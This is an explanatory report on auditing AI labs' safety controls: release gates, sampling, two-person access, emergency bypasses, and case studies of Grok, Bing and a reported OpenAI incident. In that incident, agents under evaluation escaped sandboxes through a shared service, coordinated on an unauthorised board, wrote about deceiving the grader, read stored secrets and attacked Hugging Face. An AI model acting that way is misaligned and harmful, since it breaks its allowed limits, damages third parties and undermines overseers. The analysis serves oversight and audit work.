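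In a US audit of financial controls, the auditor gives an opinion on the controls as of year end. If the company replaced a bad control in September, and the new one has run long enough to test, the PCAOB does not require the auditor to test the old one for that opinion. This makes sense for annual accounts, which a company can still correct in December. It would suit AI releases badly, because fixing a control in September does not undo a model release in March. An audit of the release rule should therefore cover the whole year, including the months before any repair.

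Brundage and colleagues note that changes to an AI system can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For the release rule, the assumptions would include the committee's membership and the version of the release software.

### Where the list of cases comes from

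Suppose the committee's secretary gives the auditor the minutes for six High-rated releases, each with three valid votes dated before the release. The auditor then knows only that the committee approved those six. A release that bypassed the committee would have left no minutes, so the auditor could not find it by checking the minutes more carefully.

The remedy is a *completeness test*, in which the auditor builds the list of cases from a source that the control's owner does not keep. The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives an example from financial accounts. An auditor who samples recorded sales cannot find goods that the company shipped but never recorded as sold, so the auditor has to start from the shipping documents and look for the matching sales.

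Deployment logs are an AI company's equivalent of shipping documents. They record which version of a model ran on which servers, and who had access to it. Suppose one year's logs show 41 model versions. Six appear in the committee's minutes, 28 have ratings below High, and four ran only inside the company, which leaves three to explain. Two are approved models under new names, with identical weights. The third is a faster variant with different weights, which the product team regarded as a minor update. Unless the company can produce either a rating below High for that variant or a report and three votes, the auditor has found a deviation that is not in the minutes.

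The auditor should also check the 28 lower-rated versions, because the easiest way to evade the rule is to rate a dangerous model Medium. This means starting with a list of every version rather than a list of "High-rated releases", which depends on the company's own ratings.

The auditor should also match records in the opposite direction, from the committee's approvals to the logs. This can reveal that the company used an approval for one version to justify releasing another, though it won't reveal releases that had no approval at all.

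The team that keeps the deployment logs may be independent of the committee but not of the people who wanted the release. It therefore helps to check the logs against a second source, such as customers' bills, which list the models they used, or the cloud provider's usage records. It is best to get the provider's records directly from the provider, but companies often pass such data on as a spreadsheet. For fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, the PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to find out how the company received and handled electronic information from outsiders, and to test it.

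Even if a log is accurate, a list drawn from it can be incomplete because the query missed some entries. According to the PCAOB's 2013 alert, inspectors found audit firms that used system reports without testing the queries that extracted the data. For example, a search for models labelled "production" will miss a model labelled "beta" that ten customers are trialling. The auditor should read the query and run it on a period when a trial is known to have taken place. These checks don't help if someone has deleted entries from the log, which is why tamper-evident logs are valuable to auditors.

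### How many cases to test

Once the list is complete, the auditor has to decide how many cases to examine. Suppose a control fails at rate *p*, and the auditor picks *n* cases at random from a long list. Each case has a chance of 1 − *p* of being clean, so the chance of seeing no deviation at all is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a control fails 5% of the time, a sample of 20 will contain no failures with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, so finding none is weak evidence that the control works. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the auditor needs a sample large enough that a control failing at rate *p* would show no failures at most 5% of the time. The sample size *n* must therefore satisfy (1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The middle column below gives the smallest such *n*, and the last column gives the sample size needed if the auditor accepts one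 failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no deviation | Cases needed with one deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

For small rates, the clean sample size is roughly 3 divided by *p*. The PCAOB's example nearly matches the middle row. If the tolerable deviation rate is 5%, an auditor who finds no deviations among 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low.

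A single deviation weakens the conclusion an auditor can draw from a sample. Suppose the auditor planned for 59 cases with no failures but finds one. A control that fails 5% of the time would produce one failure or none in about 20% of such samples, so the auditor's confidence that the failure rate is below 5% drops from 95% to 80%. With 95% confidence, the auditor can now say only that the rate is below about 8%. The auditor may want to extend the sample to 93 and accept the control if there are no more failures. But if the auditor decides this after seeing the deviation, a control that fails 5% of the time would pass about 7.5% of the time, not 5%. It is better to set the rule for extending a sample in advance.

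The cause of a deviation matters as well as the number of deviations. A vote that arrived an hour late because of a calendar error and one that a manager backdated each count as one deviation, but the PCAOB tells auditors that finding an irregularity ordinarily calls for broader consideration than finding an error. Under ISAE 3402, in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition, an auditor can treat a deviation as an anomaly, or one-off, only in "extremely rare circumstances", and must do additional work to establish with a high degree of certainty that it doesn't represent the other cases. If the evidence for a selected case is missing and no alternative test will do, the auditor counts that case as a deviation too, because otherwise a company could improve its results by losing files.

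These numbers hold only if the auditor samples at random from the whole period. Picking the ten releases that look most suspicious may well be the best use of a day, but the auditor can't draw statistical conclusions about the other releases from the results.

#### Six releases and four thousand requests

A company with six High-rated releases in a year has too few to sample. If one of the six lacked approval and the auditor examined three at random, the auditor would have a one in two chance of missing it. Both the PCAOB and ISAE 3402 provide for examining every case when a control operates rarely or when there are only a few important items. For a release rule, examining every case is little work compared with the harm a missed one could cause.

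Examining all six releases shows whether the control operated each time that year, but it is weak evidence about next year. If each release had a 39% chance of skipping the control, there would still be about a one-in-20 chance that none of the six skipped it. Confidence about the future has to come from other evidence, such as software that enforces the rule or signs that the committee takes its reviews seriously.

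Requests for access to model weights are a better subject for sampling. A large company might handle 4,000 a year, each requiring a manager's approval and a stated reason. If an auditor checked a random sample of 299 grants and found a valid approval for every one, that would support the claim that fewer than 1% lacked one. But there could still be up to 39 improper grants, and one may be enough for someone to steal the weights. If there were only one, the sample would have a 7.5% chance of including it. Sampling measures how well a routine works, but it is poor at finding rare, deliberate abuse. Where software can compare grants with their approvals, the auditor should use it to check all 4,000 and keep the manual sample for what software can't judge, such as whether the stated reason made sense.

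The PCAOB notes that sampling is also the wrong tool for testing separation of duties. If the access settings show which accounts can both request and approve a release, the auditor does not need to estimate how often one person did both.

A policy gate needs fewer tests than a human reviewer, because software treats identical inputs identically. According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, evidence about the design of an automated control may also serve as evidence of its operation, depending on the controls over changes to the program. The auditor can test each kind of input once (no votes, two votes, a vote from a former member) and check that nobody altered the gate or its settings during the year. A test in October would not reveal that an administrator had switched the gate off for one weekend in August, but the change history should.

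### Controls that have never been triggered

Some of the most important promises in safety frameworks give auditors no cases to sample. A commitment to halt development at a certain threshold, for example, may not be triggered for years. An auditor who finds no halts and no violations in that time has learned almost nothing about whether the company could or would stop.

Before accepting that the control was never needed, the auditor should search the year's evaluation results, including abandoned tests and preliminary scores, for anything at or near the threshold. It may also have gone untriggered because nobody ran the test.

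If the threshold was truly never reached, the auditor can still examine whether the power to stop training exists. Someone must have the authority to order a halt, and the auditor should ask what happens if the chief executive objects. Someone must also have an account with permission to end the training job, and a deputy must be reachable at weekends. The auditor can check these things at any time by inspecting contracts, permissions and rotas.

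A drill tests whether the parts work together. The person with authority orders a small training run to stop, at a time the staff do not know in advance. The auditor records how long the chips take to go idle, whether copies of the job continue elsewhere, and whether anyone restarts it without permission. One drill in January is poor evidence that a stop would work in December, especially if half of the team has changed. ISAE 3402 provides a precedent for repeating the drill, because it recognizes that the auditor may need to test a control at various times during the period if the control leaves no evidence behind.

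An auditor can plant a test case to check the earlier steps, where people have to notice that the control is due. With the board's agreement, the auditor could insert an invented evaluation score above the threshold and see whether it reaches the committee, or submit a safeguards report with a serious flaw and see whether anyone objects. The people who plant the case need a safe way to withdraw it, and the release system must not be able to publish the dummy model. They should also plant several cases over time because, by the formula above, a reviewer who misses half of all flawed reports will still catch three in a row one time in eight.

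A company loses almost nothing by stopping a small run for an hour, but it might lose months of work and its lead over a rival in a real halt. A successful drill therefore shows that the company is able to stop, but not whether it would be willing to in a real case. Better evidence of willingness comes from smaller decisions in which the company gave something up, such as a launch that the committee delayed, and from what later happened to the people who insisted on the delay. If there are no such cases, the auditor should report that the control is well designed, that it passed its drills and that it did not operate during the period. Calling it "effective" without that explanation would mislead readers.

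An auditor can use a partial halt, such as OpenAI's after its finding about Astra, to test whether a control operates. With access, the auditor could list every job running when the halt began, apply the company's new security requirements to each, and compare the results with the jobs that stopped.

### A test plan for the High-rated release

The plan below tests the previous section's claim that every High-rated model released during the year had, before release, votes from three of the five committee members for the current version of its safeguards report. It also tests whether the control is likely to achieve its *control objective*, which the AICPA's *AU-C §940* (2019) defines as the aim or purpose of specified controls. Here the objective is to keep dangerous models with inadequate safeguards away from the public. The auditor and whoever commissioned the audit should agree on the last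 column before the auditor sees any evidence.

| Subject | Evidence requested | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of releases | Deployment logs, customers' bills, cloud provider's records | List every version available outside the company, including trials, and match it to the company's list | A version is missing from the company's list |
| Ratings | Raw evaluation scores, thresholds in force, dated rating decisions | Reapply the thresholds to every version, including those below High | A version has no rating, or its scores meet the High threshold but its rating is lower |
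| Committee | Appointment and resignation records | Establish who the five members were on each voting date | The company counted a vote from someone who was not a member |
| Approvals | Signed votes, all versions of each report, identifiers of the model weights | Match three votes to the exact model and the current report, for every High-rated release | Fewer than three valid votes, or votes on an older report or a different model |
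| Order of events | Time of each vote and of first outside access | Compare the third valid vote with first access | Anyone outside had access before the third vote |
| Quality of review | Reports, underlying test results, members' questions, minutes | Have a qualified outsider review the same material and compare the concerns | Members overlooked a serious weakness, or approved while a serious objection had no answer |
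| Release software | Code, settings, change history, list of administrators | Try to release a dummy High-rated model with no votes, two votes and a former member's vote | The software allows any of the attempts, or someone disabled the check during the year |
| Overrides | Emergency releases, administrators' actions, interviews with engineers | Look for releases that took another route and trace each one | A High-rated model went out without three votes, whoever authorised it |
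| Power to refuse | Rejected and delayed reports, results of drills | Follow each refusal to its outcome, and plant a flawed report | A release went ahead after a refusal, or members approved the planted report |

One High-rated release without three prior votes disproves the claim, even if every other release that year complied. The PCAOB accepts that showing a control is ineffective generally takes less evidence than showing it is effective, and here a single log entry could be enough. The auditor still has to investigate why the release went ahead without the votes, because a misconfigured trial for three customers requires a different fix than an order from the chief executive.

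If the release software accepts a former member's vote, but no former member voted that year, the claim is still true but the control's design is deficient. If a model should have had a High rating and didn't, the claim is still literally true, but the control missed its objective. The auditor should report both facts, and the company should change the claim.

The review of quality is the least certain part of the plan. An outsider who finds a weakness that the committee overlooked may be more cautious, or may know about an attack discovered after the vote. To be fair to the committee, the outsider should see only what members could have seen on the day and should write down any concerns before learning how they voted. Two outsiders working separately would be better than one, because if they disagree with each other as much as with the committee, the problem is a vague standard rather than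 a careless review.

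## Approval of releases and changes, and who can bypass it

An engineer might enter the release command for a High-rated model before the safety committee has approved its safeguards report. If approval is only a custom, the command will still release the model. To prevent this, the deployment system (the software that puts new versions into service) can block any release that lacks a valid approval from someone other than the engineer.

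Approval required by custom and approval enforced by software can leave identical records in a year when everyone follows the rules. They differ when someone is in a hurry or an intruder has stolen an engineer's password, because custom alone can't block an unapproved change. Custom costs less and copes better with unforeseen situations. Software enforcement is stronger, but its strength depends on who can change the software.

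### How software enforces an approval

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes in unusual detail a check that each program must pass before it can start on Borg, the system that runs programs in Google's data centres.

Most of Google's code is in one shared repository, and at least one engineer other than the author has to approve each change to it. Google classes this code review as a form of multi-party authorisation in its security handbook. Other companies can get a similar effect with a *protected branch*, a version of the code that nobody can edit directly. The hosting software adds a proposed change to the branch only after the required people have approved it.

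An engineer could get one version of a program approved and deploy another, so Google builds each program in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who request the build. The build system issues a signed certificate that lists the source code and contains a cryptographic hash of the finished program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

When someone asks to start a program, Borg's central controller checks the program against a policy for its service. If it complies, the controller issues the credentials the program needs to identify itself to other Google services. The check applies even to people authorised to run the service. Google also requires review of the settings supplied at deployment, since a setting can change a program's behaviour as much as new code can.

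The policy is itself code, so an engineer who wants to loosen it needs a reviewer too. But Google lets services without sensitive data have a weaker policy, and in rare cases other services can get an approved exception, which may turn the gate off. Google also uses alternative controls where human review before deployment is impractical, and gives the iterative development of machine learning code as an example. That could be a very large exception at an AI company. The gate is mainly meant to protect user data, so it isn't evidence that anyone has to approve a model's safety.

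A gate can also be switched on without blocking anything. According to Google Cloud, Google first ran its policies in "dry-run mode", which records violations but lets them through. This is a sensible way to find out which legitimate releases a gate would block. An auditor still has to check which mode the gate is in, because a company could truthfully say it had installed the gate in either mode.

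### Temporary and emergency access

Model weights need a different kind of approval because the danger is that someone copies them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the safeguards the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, describes a two-person system for access to weights. An employee authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets authorisation from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

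Expiry helps because people otherwise accumulate permissions they no longer use, and an intruder can exploit any of them. A short period may still be long enough to copy a model, so Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the environment that holds the weights. The most data someone can copy out through a connection is the speed limit multiplied by the time. If the limit were 10 megabytes per second, for example, an eight-hour permission would allow 288 gigabytes to leave, and four such permissions would be enough to copy a 1,000-gigabyte model. An auditor should therefore add up each person's permissions over the year. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and expected them eventually to make it very difficult to extract weights undetected.

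Companies need a way to bypass approval in emergencies, since they can't always wait for a reviewer while a service is down. Google lets a developer override the gate with an emergency flag, which also works as a backup if the gate breaks. The developer has to write a justification. The system logs the deployment with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes a similar "breakglass" option for customers, which marks the deployment in the audit logs so staff can review it later.

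Review after the fact works for a bug fix that the company can undo, but it works badly for copying or publishing weights, because the company can't get them back once they leave its control. An emergency route should make it easy to stop a model or return to an approved version, but not to release a new one.

### The change to Grok's prompt

Early on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. After the change, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions.

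xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, called the change unauthorised. It said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that "our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quoted the same admission.

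xAI did not identify the person or disclose how they made the change, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, a DeepLearning.AI report. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether review was only a custom, or whether software enforced it and someone with enough privileges got around it. The first would call for a gate and the second for fewer people with control over the gate.

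It was the second such incident in three months. PolitiFact reports that in February, X users discovered someone had manipulated Grok so that it would not name Elon Musk, xAI's owner, in answers about who spreads misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt change that time too, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers constantly. The next serious failure came less than two months later, in July, when Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies.

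xAI kept the promise to publish, but only in part. It updated the public prompts over the July 4 weekend, and when it changed the prompt for Grok 4 later that month, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) could link to the published change. But Willison also found a gap. xAI's explanation of the July failure quoted an instruction telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and this text did not appear in the history of the published prompts. Willison called xAI's manual process for updating them inadequate and recommended an automatic one.

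There is much less evidence about the promised checks, because xAI never specified them. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the July failure came from an update to an "upstream code path" on the night of July 7, and that the company had since removed the outdated code. xAI did not blame a rogue employee in its published explanation this time. Perhaps reviewers approved the update without seeing what it would do, or perhaps the new checks covered the prompt file but not the code that fed text into it. In either case, xAI could have done exactly what it promised about prompt changes while Grok's instructions changed by another route. The outdated code could also explain Willison's gap, if it added the instruction after the software had read the published file.

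xAI took Grok offline temporarily in July, but only after users had seen the replies. The public record shows that xAI partly kept its promise to publish and that its monitoring did not prevent a second failure, but outsiders cannot tell from that record whether the new review checks exist.

### The Bing test in India

In an older case, a whole product reached users before its review. Microsoft says that in 2021 it and OpenAI set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviews models above agreed capability thresholds before their first release or "downstream deployment". Microsoft also says that GPT-4 went through this process.

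Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, alleged in the *New York Times* (Roose, 2024) that he had heard Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

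Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. The first version of the article, which the NZ Herald republished, contains only this denial. After publication, Microsoft reversed itself, and Shaw said further research had found a small test in which Bing mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand, but that the test received approval later.

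Microsoft's admission confirms the central point, that users had access to the model before the board had reviewed it. In the quoted remarks, Shaw did not address the allegation that the board took no action afterwards. It is also unclear which rule applied at the time. Shaw said that a "predecessor" to the board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 release in early 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a joint board whose processes date from 2021. Microsoft could also argue that a small test was not a "first release", although the test did give users in India access to the model.

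Nothing in the accounts suggests that any software checked for the board's approval before the test began. The later approval made the problem harder to find, because anyone who checked only whether Bing had an approval on file would have found one. Comparing the date of the approval with the date the test began would have revealed the deviation. Deployment logs would also have been better evidence than Shaw's first answer, which was the company's official position but was wrong.

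OpenAI's directors had trouble learning what the safety board had approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, recounts that in winter 2022 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about the test in India. With direct access to the approval records, Toner could have quickly checked his claim about the enhancements.

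In August 2024, two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), asked OpenAI for every instance of a product bypassing safety protocols and for the circumstances in which the company would permit it. They also asked for a flowchart showing who could veto a release and when someone could overrule them. A company with an enforced approval gate should be able to answer most of this from its policy file and logs.

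### What companies publish about two-person control

According to its report, Anthropic requires extra reviews on "some changes" to the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, names teams that own the critical parts, and makes every author sign changes cryptographically. A signature shows whose key signed a change, but not that a second person reviewed it. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, so an auditor should ask whether any change can be approved with Claude as the only reviewer.

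The report acknowledges the limits of these controls. The version of Anthropic's policy then in force put "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, and its definition of them includes anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process weights. The standard therefore did not commit Anthropic to preventing deliberate theft by the people who use the two-person system. Anthropic claims only that an attacker who takes over one account is less likely to reach the weights. The company also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do, so an auditor should ask for the list of those exceptions on the first day.

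Other companies publish less about model weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval among its protections without elaborating. Google's account of its approval gate is more detailed than either company's, but it covers production software.

Outsiders have confirmed some of this. Anthropic says that third parties audited the initial design of its new controls and suggested important improvements, and that outside testers simulate attacks. It also holds a SOC 2 Type 2 report. But Anthropic's account does not establish that the SOC 2 auditor tested the two-person system, and it includes no outside finding on how often employees got access without a second person's approval. Google uses its gate to automate some compliance checks on its financial reporting systems, so its financial auditors may have examined parts of it, but they would have had little reason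 to examine how it protects model weights. For now, the public has outside evidence about the design of two-person control over weights, but must rely on the companies' own statements that it operates.

### Testing the gate

An auditor with inside access can do much better, starting by listing everyone who can change the gate itself. The list begins with the administrators of the code repository and the deployment system, the owners of the policy file, and the holders of the signing keys. The auditor then adds anyone who could give themselves one of those roles, and repeats this until no new names appear.

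For example, a policy file might name three administrators. Two other people can add members to the administrators' group, and four people on the IT help desk can replace an administrator's lost security key. The list of people who can bypass approval therefore has nine names. It should also include automated accounts, AI agents with their own credentials, and staff at the cloud provider. The most important figure is the smallest number of people who could together push through an unapproved release. If one help-desk worker could do it alone, the company does not have two-person control, whatever the policy file requires. The list will never be empty, because someone must be able to repair a broken gate, but changing the gate should require a second person, just as a release does.

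Next, the auditor attempts unapproved changes in a safe copy of the release system, using a dummy model. Besides submitting a change with no approval, the auditor should try to:

- approve a change from a second account that belongs to its author
- edit a change after someone else has approved it
- alter the system prompt, or code that adds text to it, without touching the model
- weaken the gate's policy without a reviewer
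- release the model while the approval service is offline

The last attempt shows whether the gate blocks everything or lets everything through when it fails. These results apply to the real system only if the copy has the same code and settings, so the auditor should check that their hashes match.

The auditor then runs the completeness test on deployed versions and their approvals, matching them by hash because two versions with the same name can differ. For a chatbot's system prompt, the results might look like this invented example:

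| Prompt version | First in use | Approval on file | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7c1e | March 3, 10:05 | Second engineer, March 3, 09:40 | Valid |
| b240 | March 9, 02:50 | None | Unapproved change |
| 91fa | March 12, 14:00 | Second engineer, for version 91f0 | Someone edited the prompt after approval |
| e83d | March 20, 22:10 | Second engineer, March 21, 11:00 | Late approval, acceptable only under the emergency rule |

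The auditor should hash the full text that the software assembles and sends to the model, because a hash of the file in the repository could miss a change like the one xAI described in July. Willison did a rough version of this test, without access to any logs, when he compared xAI's explanation with its published prompts.

The auditor reviews every use of emergency access, checking whether there was a real emergency, whether the person did only what it required, when the access ended, and whether someone else reviewed the change afterwards. Comparing the emergency accounts' login records with the written justifications can reveal uses that nobody explained. If engineers used the emergency route once during an outage and eleven times in the week of a product launch, they were probably using it that week to avoid waiting for approval.

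## Whether an alarm leads to a decision to stop

An approval gate can block a release, but a model can also do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. During that period companies rely on alarms, and an alarm prevents harm only if five things happen:

1. A monitor or a person produces a signal.
2. Someone sees the signal.
3. That person recognises what it means.
4. The matter reaches someone with the authority to stop the work.
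5. The work stops.

A company can keep the promises in its governance documents even when one of these steps fails. For example, if its safety framework promises monitoring and a prompt response, the company keeps that promise when a monitor raises an alert and staff investigate within the hour, even if they then close the ticket and let the test continue.

An alarm can be unreliable even when each step works fairly well. If each of the five steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, a signal leads to a halt only 0.9^5, or 59%, of the time. Several signals should make up for this. With three independent signals, the chance that none leads to a halt is 0.41^3, or about 7%. If a company fails to halt after three signals in a row, probably either one step is much weaker than the company thinks or the three failures have a common cause.

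OpenAI had at least three warnings before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The dates

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that most of the activity took place while the models were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that require writing working attack code for known software flaws. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

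| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged network scanning, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 4–6 | Agents overloaded an internal service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took the service offline, fixed the known flaws and rebuilt it |
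| July 7 | | Restarted the cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | Nothing |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Nothing |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | The security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping ExploitGym runs |
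| July 20–21 | OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion | Told Hugging Face, then the public |

No control at OpenAI detected the intrusion into Hugging Face. The July 19 alert concerned attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. While investigating the alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials. By then, Hugging Face had noticed the intruder, shut it out, reported it to law enforcement and published a warning, without knowing who was responsible. It later counted more than 17,600 hacking actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). Hugging Face's detection did not depend on OpenAI's sensors or staff, so it could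 work when OpenAI's detection failed.

The trouble may have begun before July. In September, outside researchers said that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May (Reuters, in CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, 2026). OpenAI's report had already acknowledged that agents used exposed Hugging Face accounts in May, but the company said it had no evidence linking this to the July intrusion.

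### Isolation

OpenAI meant the sandboxes to keep agents off the internet and, in most runs, away from one another. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them use a shared internal service that supplied it. That service had previously unknown flaws and became a way around the isolation.

OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox. The sandbox could well have passed a test of its own barriers, since the agents had no direct internet connection. An auditor can learn more by assuming that something next to the sandbox has already failed. In a safe copy of the system, the auditor gives testers full control of the shared service and asks them to contact a harmless server outside. If they succeed, the isolation depends on that one service having no undiscovered flaws. The testers don't need to find a flaw to run this test, which is useful because an auditor is unlikely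 to know about a vulnerability that the software's maker has missed.

Blocked attempts deserve attention too, because they show that something is trying to get past a control, even if the control worked that time. OpenAI's table of events lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on July 6, after the rebuild. On July 9, its network controls blocked an agent that later got out by another route. An auditor could make several forbidden requests from a test account and see whether anyone receives an alert.

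### Monitoring

An OpenAI security tool that monitored networks and accounts raised alerts on June 27 and July 19. The company also had chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. These covered many training runs and most of the staff's use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in this incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

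The missing monitors would have had a large written record to review. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the outside review by METR and Redwood Research that about 1,200 agents had sent 70,000 messages on the unauthorised board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. OpenAI found that the agents wrote very explicitly about deceiving the automated grader but showed little sign of trying to thwart human reviewers. However, people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Reuters that employees have difficulty watching every system in real time because the company often runs several evaluations at once.

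A completeness test would have exposed this gap without requiring any insight into AI behaviour. The auditor gets the list of running evaluations from the scheduling system and checks which monitors received data from each one that day. This would have shown that ExploitGym had no chain-of-thought monitor. In evaluations that do have one, the auditor can plant a dummy agent that writes about leaving its sandbox, then measure how long a human takes to respond.

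#### The report of disconnected monitors

On July 24, Reuters reported a more serious allegation. One unnamed person said that monitoring systems "had been disconnected" in earlier tests of the models. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* carries the Reuters story, and Security Affairs quotes the wording used here. Reuters did not say who or what disconnected the systems, and it could not establish a link to the July escape. The Decoder wrote that the models shut down the monitoring, which goes further than Reuters did. An engineer might equally have switched a monitor off to save computing power, or a sensor might have failed.

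OpenAI said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to specify them. Its technical report, published a month later, does not mention disconnected monitors. OpenAI admitted that chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations, but this doesn't confirm the allegation, since it may never have connected them. The allegation therefore rests on one anonymous source.

An auditor with inside access could probably settle it. Monitoring sensors normally send regular messages to show that they are working, so a disconnection leaves a gap. The auditor would list the gaps during each test and check the change history to see which account, if any, altered the monitor's settings just before each one. This works only if the models under test cannot edit the records. On July 19 agents read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the security tool's sensors.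 OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials against the tool, but an auditor should ask whether they could have.

### Recognition and escalation

By June 27 at least two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board. The team that noticed it in late May had also seen forbidden internet access. The June responders had worked out that agents were using the board and moving through the network. Yet OpenAI says that when the service failed in July, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know that the board existed or what the communication between agents meant. Their staff rebuilt the service and wiped the board as a side effect.

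Little of this failure is obvious only in hindsight, because people could have passed on a record of what two teams had already seen without predicting a new kind of attack.

The on-call staff's judgment on June 27 is easier to understand. ExploitGym's tasks require agents to attack software, so a security tool monitoring it will raise alerts even when nothing is wrong. When the staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, they may have taken the run as an innocent explanation. This is a guess, since OpenAI has not published their reasons, but the problem is common with alarms on dangerous tests because the test itself seems to explain the alert.

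OpenAI also tended to classify such events as security faults. It says on its page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion primarily as a security issue and only later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI employee told *TIME* that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch them. A patch closes one route but doesn't address why the model was looking for a way out, and a persistent model may find another route.

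An auditor can test escalation with a walkthrough. For the May sighting, the auditor would ask for the first written record, the names of everyone who received it, and the date it reached someone who could stop the training. An auditor who did this in June would probably have found a record that nobody had escalated. To test recognition, the auditor can run a drill that gives on-call engineers a realistic case in which agents from separate tests are exchanging messages. The auditor watches whether they stop the run, call a leader or close the ticket, and repeats the drill with different engineers, because one cautious person can make a weak procedure look good.

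The missed warnings also affected the research model itself, which trained during the weeks when the board and the internet access were available. OpenAI later found that in one of its training runs the model had increasingly probed forbidden infrastructure, and that some of this behaviour was rewarded. Stopping in late May might therefore have prevented some of the training that led to the July attack, as well as closing the route out.

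### The authority to stop

According to the technical report, the on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". It is unclear whom they advised, who made the decision, and whether they could have halted the run themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially no reasoning by OpenAI employees. The omission matters because the staff need better criteria if they misjudged the danger, but more authority if they lacked the power to interrupt an important test. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

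Some warnings apparently reached senior executives. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees emailed executives months before the intrusion to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said no further security measures followed. The *Times* had seen messages, which makes this stronger evidence than an anonymous recollection. The emails were a general warning about monitoring and don't show that executives knew about the escapes, but they do suggest that the gap in monitoring had been noticed.

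The decision to restart matters as well as the decision to stop. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, two days after finding that someone had taken administrator control of the internal service. Staff had fixed the flaws they knew about, but agents reached the internet again within about a day. A stricter rule would require more than fixing known flaws. Someone outside the testing team would also have to confirm that the company understood what the agents had been doing. An auditor could test such a rule by asking who approved each of the last few restarts and what that person knew at the time.

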